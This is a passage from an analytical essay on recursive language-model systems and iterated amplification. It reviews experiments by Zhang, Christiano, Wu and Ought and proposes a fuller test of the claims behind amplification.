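Zhang and colleagues trained only the root of the RLM. They reasoned that language models can already do what a leaf does, which is read some text and answer a question. The hard part is learning to write the code that divides the text and calls the leaves. To train RLM-Qwen3-8B, they collected 2,250 runs by Qwen3-Coder and kept about 1,000, discarding those that scored zero or ended after one turn. They also corrected common mistakes in how Qwen3-Coder marked its final answer. Each turn of the root became a separate training example. After 48 H100-hours of training, RLM-Qwen3-8B scored a median of 28% higher across four benchmarks unrelated to the training tasks.

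They also trained a 4-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning on MRCRv2, where a model must find and reproduce a particular passage among several similar ones. The model trained as a depth-1 RLM on texts of 32,000 to 64,000 tokens with two similar passages. The method it learned also worked on texts of up to a million tokens with eight similar passages.

In *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* (November 2026), Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab extended this to six kinds of task, with test inputs 2 to 64 times as long as those in training. The RLM's scores on long inputs closely followed its scores on short ones, while the plain model's did not. They attribute this to each call in a long task still being similar to the calls in a short one. The root writes much the same code but loops over more pieces, and each helper still reads a short piece.

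On MRCRv2 and on questions about large graphs, an agent that could run code but not call helpers also coped well with longer inputs, because the same short program worked at any length. On OOLONG, where a model has to interpret each line, the RLM needed its helpers. The RLM also applied what it had learned to new subjects. For instance, after training on sorting questions by type of answer, it did better at questions about spam messages.

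Running whole trees during training takes a lot of compute, and Gandhi and colleagues had asked for substitutes that need less. Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab trained a larger model, RLM-27B, in synthetic environments where invented replies replace those of real helpers. On eight difficult benchmarks, it scored 26.9% higher on average than the same model without this training and used about half as many tokens.

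All these models were trained at depth 1. Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab justify this by saying that depth 1 is as expressive as greater depths. This agrees with the theorems of Yang, Srebro and Li for any fixed depth, but not for unlimited depth. In the November experiments, Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab also used some deeper recursion by letting RLMs call complete RLMs, so that a trained solver can handle one part of a larger task. This suggests that a system could gain depth by reusing what a model learned at depth 1, without training on deep trees from the start.

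### Crafting games and open questions

TextCraft-Synth is almost ideal for recursion. The recipes form a tree, and an agent can look up an item's ingredients and how many levels of crafting it needs. The instructions strongly recommend delegating intermediate items and suggest how many steps to give a helper for each level. All agents share one inventory, so the parent can use a finished item immediately, without relying on a written answer it might misread. A program can check each sub-task by counting items.

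A question such as whether a city should replace its buses with trams has none of these features. One could split it by cost, ridership and pollution, or by district, and nothing in the question shows which split is better. No program can check a helper's forecast of ridership 20 years from now. A language model could judge the forecast, but it may accept a wrong forecast that sounds convincing.

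The other benchmarks lie in between. DeepDive's questions come from following links through a network of facts, so each has a hidden chain of sub-questions that the agent must reconstruct. On DeepDive and Oolong-Real, GPT-5-mini judged the helpers' work. The gains were smaller than in the crafting game, but the models, context limits and tasks also differed, so the weaker checks may not be the reason.

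RAO's tests suggest that exact checks on sub-tasks are useful but not essential. When helpers received the root's reward, the trained agents solved 79% of medium crafting tasks, ten percentage points less than with separate checks. SERA also outperformed RAO in the shared kitchen, where no program can check an arbitrary sub-task.

*From Delegation to Coordination* (2026) applies a similar idea to web research. A main agent and its subagents share one model and train together. A judge estimates whether each subagent's report helped or harmed the final answer. This keeps helpful subagents from being penalised when the team fails and harmful ones from being credited when it succeeds. The judge can consult a reference answer during training, but the agents never see it.

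All these methods still need a way to score the final result. TextCraft-Synth and TextWorld-Sync check the result exactly, and the question sets come with known answers. Lyu and colleagues leave tasks without such a check to future work. For a question like the one about trams, training could reward only answers that a judge finds convincing.

Gandhi and colleagues point out another limit, which is that their sub-tasks mostly look like smaller versions of the parent task, whereas a software project may need one helper to find a bug, another to fix it and a third to test the result. They also trained a separate model for each benchmark. The RLM results show that some strategies transfer between subjects, but the tasks had similar structures, such as labelling every item and then counting.

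### Are current models just badly managed?

*The "Mismanaged Geniuses" Hypothesis* (Zhang, Li and Khattab, April 2026) argues that the best language models are already capable enough for the next large advance, and that they fail at long tasks because people and programs divide the work badly. It proposes that each call should receive a problem of a kind the model can already solve, and that the model should also be able to choose the division. The next step would be to train models to manage themselves, which Zhang, Li and Khattab expect to be more efficient than continuing to make them larger.

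In the main example, MRCRv2, a 4-billion-parameter model in an RLM solved almost none of the million-token tasks before training and all of them after training on short ones. The model could probably read a passage well enough from the start, and it learned how to organise the search.

A harder test is LongCoT-mini, whose problems consist of parts that models can solve separately. Its creators found that RLMs often did worse than the plain model, and concluded that RLMs do poorly when the parts depend on each other in complicated ways. Zhang and Khattab, in *A Mini Exercise on the Mismanaged Geniuses Hypothesis (RLMs on LongCoT)*, replied that code can describe such dependencies as easily as any others. They read the runs of an RLM with GPT-5.2 and found that most of its failures on mathematics and computer science came from trying to solve a part by brute force until the program crashed.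 The root also rarely checked its helpers' answers. The hints behind the RLM's 15-point gain came from advice that Claude Code wrote after they asked it to read the runs. Similar advice generally made the plain model worse.

This shows that GPT-5.2 could do better with better management, but not that it could manage itself. Another model wrote the advice after studying failures on the same benchmark, and the advice explained how the problems were structured. The improvement was also uneven:

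| | Plain GPT-5.2 | RLM with advice | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 26.0% | 32.0% | +6.0 |
| Computer science | 40.4% | 46.0% | +5.6 |
| Chemistry | 37.0% | 52.0% | +15.0 |
| Logic | 53.6% | 99.0% | +45.4 |
| Chess | 36.6% | 99.0% | +62.4 |

Logic and chess account for about 80% of the total gain. The LongCoT paper had already pointed out that an RLM can write programs that solve these problems directly, so much of the improvement may come from running code rather than from dividing the work among helpers.

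Even with the advice, the RLM failed 68% of the mathematics problems. Bad management may explain some of these failures, but small errors can add up even under a good plan. Voting could help, as it did for MAKER, but supporters of the hypothesis could count voting as better management too. The hypothesis is hard to refute because they can blame almost any failure on not having found the right plan yet. A stricter test would be to give a model an expert's decomposition, with complete briefs and reliable checks, and see which problems it still couldn't solve.

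## What shallow systems show about amplification

For iterated amplification to work, a model must do better with helpers, a new model must learn the combined answers, and the next round must improve again when the new model serves as the helper. Most self-calling systems only add helpers. Older experiments with algorithms, novels and human judges went further in some respects, but none tried the whole scheme on a realistic task.

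### Five claims to test separately

Amplification combines five claims, and an experiment can support one of them without testing the others:

- *Consultation.* Someone who can consult copies of a model answers better than one copy alone.
- *Repetition.* The answers keep improving when better models replace the helpers.
- *Decomposition.* People or models can split hard questions into parts that the helpers can answer.
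- *Distillation.* A model that trains on the combined answers keeps the improvement without making the calls.
- *Fidelity.* The trained model still answers in the way the person would want.

Christiano and colleagues require only a small gain from consultation. If ten agents together do just 10% better than one, their answers can still train a better agent. If each round added another 10%, ten rounds would multiply performance by about 2.6. A single 10% gain is easy to achieve, so the main doubt is whether each round would produce another.

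One successful round of amplification doesn't mean that more rounds will keep improving X. Suppose H asks X the same question nine times and returns the most common answer. This often beats a single reply, so training X on the result counts as a round of amplification. But after enough rounds, X always gives the answer that was most common at the start, so further voting changes nothing. On questions where that answer was wrong, X has become worse. To keep improving X, H has to ask something different, such as a smaller question.

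### Algorithms learned from their decompositions

The 2018 experiments by Christiano and colleagues tested consultation, repetition and distillation together. Besides the permutation task, X had to find the distance between two points in a network, work out the value of a variable from a list of definitions, add up a function over all inputs that fit a pattern, and find the label of a group of connected points. A hard-coded program played H. It could look up single facts, such as where σ sends one number, and asked X about anything larger.

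The researchers consulted this program only 6,000 to 24,000 times per task, because a second model learned to imitate it. Ordinary training on correct answers took tens of millions of examples. X learned all five tasks without being trained on correct answers, and almost as quickly as a model that was.

On the permutation task, the researchers also tracked accuracy by recursion depth. The hardest questions, about 32 to 63 applications of σ, correspond to a tree with four levels of helpers, because H can look up a single application itself. At each depth, H and X together were slightly less accurate than X alone one level down, because they needed several correct answers from X at once. X was also less accurate than the combined system it was imitating. These losses were small enough that X still learned to answer the deep questions.

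The network task doesn't correspond to a finite tree. To find the first step on the route from x to y, H asks X the same question. H then gets a second candidate, either by asking again or by picking a random neighbour of x, and keeps whichever seems closer to y. An ordinary recursive program written this way would call itself forever. The method works in training because X returns its current best guess, which H can sometimes improve on. Amplification can therefore progress through repeated small corrections, and a depth limit in a self-calling system doesn't measure those corrections.

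These experiments are the best evidence that repetition and distillation can work together. But the researchers wrote the decompositions themselves, and they say the results provide no evidence about whether people can break down interesting real tasks. The experiments also barely tested fidelity, since X only had to match an algorithm and each question had one correct answer.

### Summaries of whole novels

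A team at OpenAI that Christiano helped to manage then tried a task with no exact answer. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) trained GPT-3 models to summarise novels averaging more than 100,000 words. The models could read only 2,048 tokens at a time, so a program cut each book into about 200 passages. The model summarised each passage, then summarised groups of 10 to 13 summaries, and continued until one summary was left. These trees of summaries usually had a depth of 3.

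Wu and colleagues say their approach "can be thought of as a specific instantiation of iterated amplification", except that a fixed program splits the task and training starts from the leaves instead of using the entire tree. A more important difference here is that the model never learns to summarise a book without the summaries below it, so the system has to run the whole tree for every book. Each run also received earlier summaries from its own level, which weak HCH doesn't allow.

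For the main test, two people read each of 40 popular books from 2020, wrote their own summaries and rated the other summaries from 1 to 7. Just over 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6, and just over 15% scored 5. On average, the model's summaries were much worse than the human ones. They often read like lists of events, and one summary of Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land* never mentioned his presidency.

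The evidence on repetition is mixed. Extra training on the lowest level generally led to better summaries one level up, as amplification predicts, though Wu and colleagues did not measure this systematically. Training on the upper levels added little. A model trained only on the first group of passages and their combined summary did about as well as one trained on the full tree, and the last full-tree model was noticeably worse than the one before it. The researchers could not explain the drop and did not rule out a bug. One possible cause is that summaries got worse further up the tree, which made them harder to judge. Raters agreed with each other less when the text they had to summarise was less coherent.

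The ratings used in training could also miss errors from lower levels. Raters compared each summary with the text the model had received, which above the lowest level was a set of other summaries, so a faithful summary of mistaken summaries could score well. Final summaries scored lower than the work at any single level because they contained the errors of every level. Good ratings at each node are therefore weak evidence that the root's answer is what the person wanted. Wu and colleagues suggested letting raters consult the original book, but the models' short contexts made this difficult.

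Splitting the work made human feedback practical. A person needed over 12 hours to read a book and at least another hour to write the summary. A single task from the tree could be done more than 50 times faster.

It also lost information. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks for a woman's hand for a dance. The model was given the passage without the wider scene and summarized it as a marriage proposal. Wu and colleagues also worried about losing themes that build up through small details, such as growing resentment, because each detail may be too minor to include in a chapter summary.

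A side experiment suggests that part of this loss occurs because the lower nodes don't have the question the root must answer. Wu and colleagues tested 100 questions about books and films, including each question at every node of its tree. They judged that 29 could be answered correctly from the final result, compared with 10 when the model wrote ordinary summaries. This method is close to the prompt prefixing described earlier and has a similar drawback, because each new question requires a new tree.

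The books in the study averaged roughly 120,000 tokens, which would fit in GPT-5's 272,000-token context window. A task that needed three levels of recursion in 2021 therefore now needs none, because of longer context windows rather than distillation. Longer windows also remove one of the two reasons Wu and colleagues gave for not trying distillation. The other still applies, since a distilled model would also have to read the whole book, and reading the passages already took most of the computation.

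### Human judges and film reviews

Ought (2020) tested whether people could judge an argument when each saw only one piece of it. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was very likely true or very likely false. The expert supported the claim with subclaims and quotations, and a second expert added quotations against it. Judges who had not read the review then rated single steps, such as whether some quotations supported a subclaim. A claim passed only if every step passed.

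| What the judges saw | Steps per claim | Correct verdicts | True claims accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 1 | 55% | 8% |
| The claim with quotations | 1 | 65% | 36% |
| Subclaims, each with quotations | 4.2 | 69% | 42% |

Ought calls the last two rows depth 1 and depth 2, but by the count used here they are depth 0 and depth 1, because a claim with quotations needs only one judgement. The gap between those rows is about two claims out of 50, and Ought says its results don't show whether the two differ. Ought also chose the passing marks for each row after seeing the data. With other settings, accuracy in the last row ranged from 55% to 67%.

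The mistakes are more informative than the totals. In one setting, judges accepted nine false claims, and in eight cases they didn't notice that key evidence was missing. One false claim was that a film featured high-school activists. The quotations called the activists "kids" and "brats", which seemed to support the claim, but the evidence that they were older was scattered across the review and hard to quote briefly. Small questions can still be difficult because a judge has to notice missing evidence.

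Judges also rejected 12 true claims under that setting. For six of them, the evidence was too indirect or ambiguous for a small tree. Ought proposed deeper trees and hoped that a depth-5 tree would settle many more claims than a depth-2 tree. But a depth-5 tree with four subclaims under each claim has 341 steps. If judges wrongly rejected 1% of sound steps, only 3% of true claims would pass. A deeper version would need much more reliable judges or a rule that tolerates some rejected steps.

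Ought also tried relay programming, in which each participant worked on a hard programming puzzle for a few minutes before passing a shared document to the next. One participant reported that people spent their turns catching up and repeating each other's work, until someone ignored the notes and solved the puzzle alone. Ought classifies such a chain as iteration, which it treats separately from recursion. Nobody handed out sub-questions, so the recursion depth was 0. Although sceptics often cite the result as a failure of decomposition, it is better evidence about passing on half-finished work, as in Liu's chains of agents.

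Evans, one of the researchers on the film-review study, presented it as evidence about whether amplification, debate and related approaches could work. A reader later asked what had come of the work and what that implied for these approaches. By 2022, Ought was reportedly looking at whether better interfaces and machine learning could make decomposition work. The experiments had shown that decomposition was difficult with the people, time limits and tools Ought used, but not that it was impossible.

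### How self-calling systems compare

In a depth-1 system, the root acts as H and the helpers act as X, so one run resembles the amplification half of a single round. The comparison is loose because an RLM doesn't have to produce training data for a better helper. Zhang and colleagues define the RLM as "an inference-time scaffold", a way of running a model, and built it to handle long inputs.

| Claim | Best evidence | What is missing |
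|---|---|---|
| Consultation | Helpers improved all four results on OOLONG | On other benchmarks, most of the gain came from code |
| Repetition | X learned deep questions in the 2018 tasks | Realistic tasks with several rounds of improvement |
| Decomposition | Models can split long lists and novels | Questions with no obvious split |
| Distillation | X answered the 2018 questions without calls | A distilled model for open-ended tasks |
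| Fidelity | Some book summaries earned high human ratings | Checks on what the person wanted, beyond a score |

Consultation therefore has reasonable support, at least for tasks that require a model to interpret a lot of text. Repeated attempts sometimes do as well as helpers, but by the standard of Christiano and colleagues this doesn't matter, because both methods produce better answers to train on. But when the gain comes from running code, which can search a million tokens, a model that trains on the results may learn the answers without getting better at judging or dividing a question.

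Results at greater depth are weaker evidence about repeated amplification than they seem. An RLM uses the same models however many levels it has, and its helpers are often weaker than its root, whereas each round of amplification should provide a stronger helper. A fall in accuracy at depth 2, such as the one Wang reported, shows that an untrained model can manage a larger tree badly, but not that a second round of training would fail.

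A shallow system could also contain the results of deep recursion. Suppose X has already learned to apply σ 32 times in one step. H can then answer a question about 64 applications with two calls. An observer would see a tree of depth 1, although the full tree, in which H looks up single applications itself, has five levels of helpers. If a company had trained a model this way, its depth-1 system might represent a very deep tree.

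However, this possibility doesn't strengthen the current evidence. The RLM experiments used general-purpose models, and nothing in the results suggests that such training explains their abilities. RLM-Qwen3-8B and the agents that Gandhi and colleagues trained still make all their calls, so neither tests distillation in Christiano's sense.

Supporters of HCH can fairly reply that its nodes are idealised people, and that a person with time to think would not return a Python error as an answer or keep recounting a finished list. Failures like these are therefore weak evidence against HCH as a definition of good judgement. They are stronger evidence against iterated amplification, which has to start with real people and models. By the same reasoning, language models' successes are also weak evidence in favour of HCH.

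### The dispute over dividing work

Critics often describe HCH as an infinite bureaucracy. They argue that anyone who has worked in a medium-sized company has seen how badly people divide intellectual work, because explaining a task can be harder than doing it. One engineer argues that ten people can design a complicated device better than one if they talk constantly and understand much of each other's work. The engineer expects that a hundred people with a tenth of the time each would fail, because the best way to solve a problem with a laser may be to change an algorithm or to find out that the customer needed something else.

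Christiano and colleagues had already argued for amplification by pointing to human organisations, which often outperform individuals. They argued that copies of the agent X should be easier to coordinate than employees. The copies have no competing careers or loyalties, can work one after another, and can waste a great deal of effort as long as the result improves.

Critics accept that groups can achieve more than individuals, but point out that someone in the group usually spends months understanding the whole problem, and HCH has no such person. They also doubt that office politics is the main obstacle, since well-meaning people in small companies still struggle to coordinate. Good intentions might not protect the tree from bad ideas either. If each parent passes on the most convincing reply, a very large tree may select for persuasive claims, whether or not they are true.

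The best reply is that the designer of a tree can develop one elaborate procedure and give it to every copy, while a company has to train every employee in a new way of working. A prominent critic accepted this point and added that researchers should then test such procedures on people as a priority. Ought's participants had little chance to develop one. At least one supporter of decomposition had also predicted the poor relay results. He expected a puzzle that takes one person about five hours to need more than 250 hours of work in ten-minute turns. The failure surprised neither side, so it did little to settle the argument.

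The two sides also disagree about how much of the work has to be divisible. Production lines show that some work splits well, but critics reply that using decomposition as the main way to align AI means splitting every sub-problem, and that a single indivisible one could ruin the result. This is a serious objection to HCH with 15-minute workers. It applies less to amplification, because X can learn to treat a question as a whole, and training stalls only where H can't find any sub-questions that help improve on X's answer.

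The evidence so far suggests that how often that would happen varies by task. Long lists split cleanly, novels split with losses, and command-line work split so badly in Yuan and colleagues' tests that helpers lowered the score. These results don't show how much of the work needed for alignment can be split as cleanly as a list.

### Limits of models, people or reasoning

A newer form of the dispute starts from how AI companies train language models. They have relied heavily on reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, and much less on amplification. One sceptic of HCH asked whether this means that language models are too weak to amplify, that human reasoning is too weak for HCH ever to have worked, or that no reasoner can improve without limit just by consulting itself.

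One answer was that language models have a shortcoming that developers can fix, but that HCH has its own limit because thinking can't replace evidence. No number of copies can work out a measurement that nobody has taken, and running an experiment often takes fewer resources than reasoning about its result. In a chaotic system such as the weather, small measurement errors grow until a long-range forecast is useless, however much thought goes into it. Giving the nodes access to experiments would help, though the system would then use more than a person's considered judgement.

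Another answer was that current training already resembles amplification in one respect, because a model spends a long time finding a solution and training then makes it faster at finding similar ones. But this kind of reinforcement learning usually has an outside check on the answer, whereas in amplification the only standard is how H combines the replies.

The companies' choice is therefore weak evidence against amplification. Christiano and colleagues proposed it for tasks where neither a program nor a person can supply a good training signal, and noted that training is straightforward when a program can check the answers. A company with millions of checkable problems in mathematics and programming would probably use them first even if amplification worked. The choice also means amplification has had less testing at scale than its rival, so its limits are harder to judge.

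### A fairer test

A test of repetition needs tasks that one level of helpers can't handle. Long inputs alone don't guarantee this, because Yang and colleagues proved that a root can pass a very long computation through one helper after another. The test therefore has to limit both how many calls each node makes and how much it reads. If a node can make four calls and each leaf can read 8,000 tokens, a text of 512,000 tokens needs three levels. The question should also depend on interpreting every line, so that the system can't use code as a shortcut. These limits are artificial, like the 15 minutes that a worker gets in Ought's version of HCH. A second set of tasks could be naturally deep, such as tracing a fault through several layers of software.

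A comparison of recursion depths should give every depth the same model, tools and total budget. Otherwise, a deeper tree could win because its helpers can run code or because it does more work. The comparison should also include a single agent that summarises as it goes and a vote over repeated runs, each with that same budget. Amplification doesn't strictly have to beat these two, since it only needs to beat one copy of X, but including them would show whether an improvement comes from splitting the question or from extra computation.

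Researchers should log how deep each run goes and where its errors start. They can measure e, the error rate in the earlier formula, by giving a node correct replies from all its helpers and counting how often it still gets the answer wrong. They can measure s by replacing one of those replies with a mistake and counting how often that spoils the answer. With both numbers, they could predict the accuracy of a deeper tree before running it. If the real tree did worse than predicted, its nodes would probably be sharing errors or sending bad briefs.

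The next step is to distil the depth-1 system by training a new model on its answers, then replace the helpers with that model and repeat the process for several more rounds. A second model should train on majority votes to test whether splitting questions adds anything. The researchers would use the answer key only for evaluation. Each round's training also has to cover the sub-questions that will come up in later rounds.

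Fidelity to a person's priorities needs a separate measure. Christiano and colleagues give the example of comparing two designs for a public transport system, which requires deciding how much cost matters compared with access or reliability. A person could write down these priorities at the start, and researchers could check after each round whether the model still follows them, especially when a persuasive helper recommends something else. Independent experts with access to all the evidence should judge the results, because Wu and colleagues found that work can look good at every level and still produce a poor final answer.

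| Possible result | Claim it would count against |
|---|---|
| The system does no better than one copy of the model | Consultation |
| Nodes fail even with correct replies to their sub-questions | Decomposition |
| The system improves, but the model trained on its answers doesn't | Distillation |
| The first round helps and later rounds don't | Repetition |
| Scores rise while the answers drift from the person's priorities | Fidelity |

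The test would also have to be much larger than most of the experiments so far. Researchers would need about 2,200 questions at each depth to have an 80% chance of detecting a real rise from 65% to 69%, the gap in Ought's study. They would need about 330 at each depth to detect a rise from 65% to 75%. Using the same questions at every depth would reduce these numbers.

Language models could answer 330 questions fairly cheaply. A version with people would be better evidence about HCH, but a tree of depth 3 with four helpers per parent needs 85 workers. If each worker spent 15 minutes, one question would take about 21 hours of human work, and all 330 would take about 7,000 hours.
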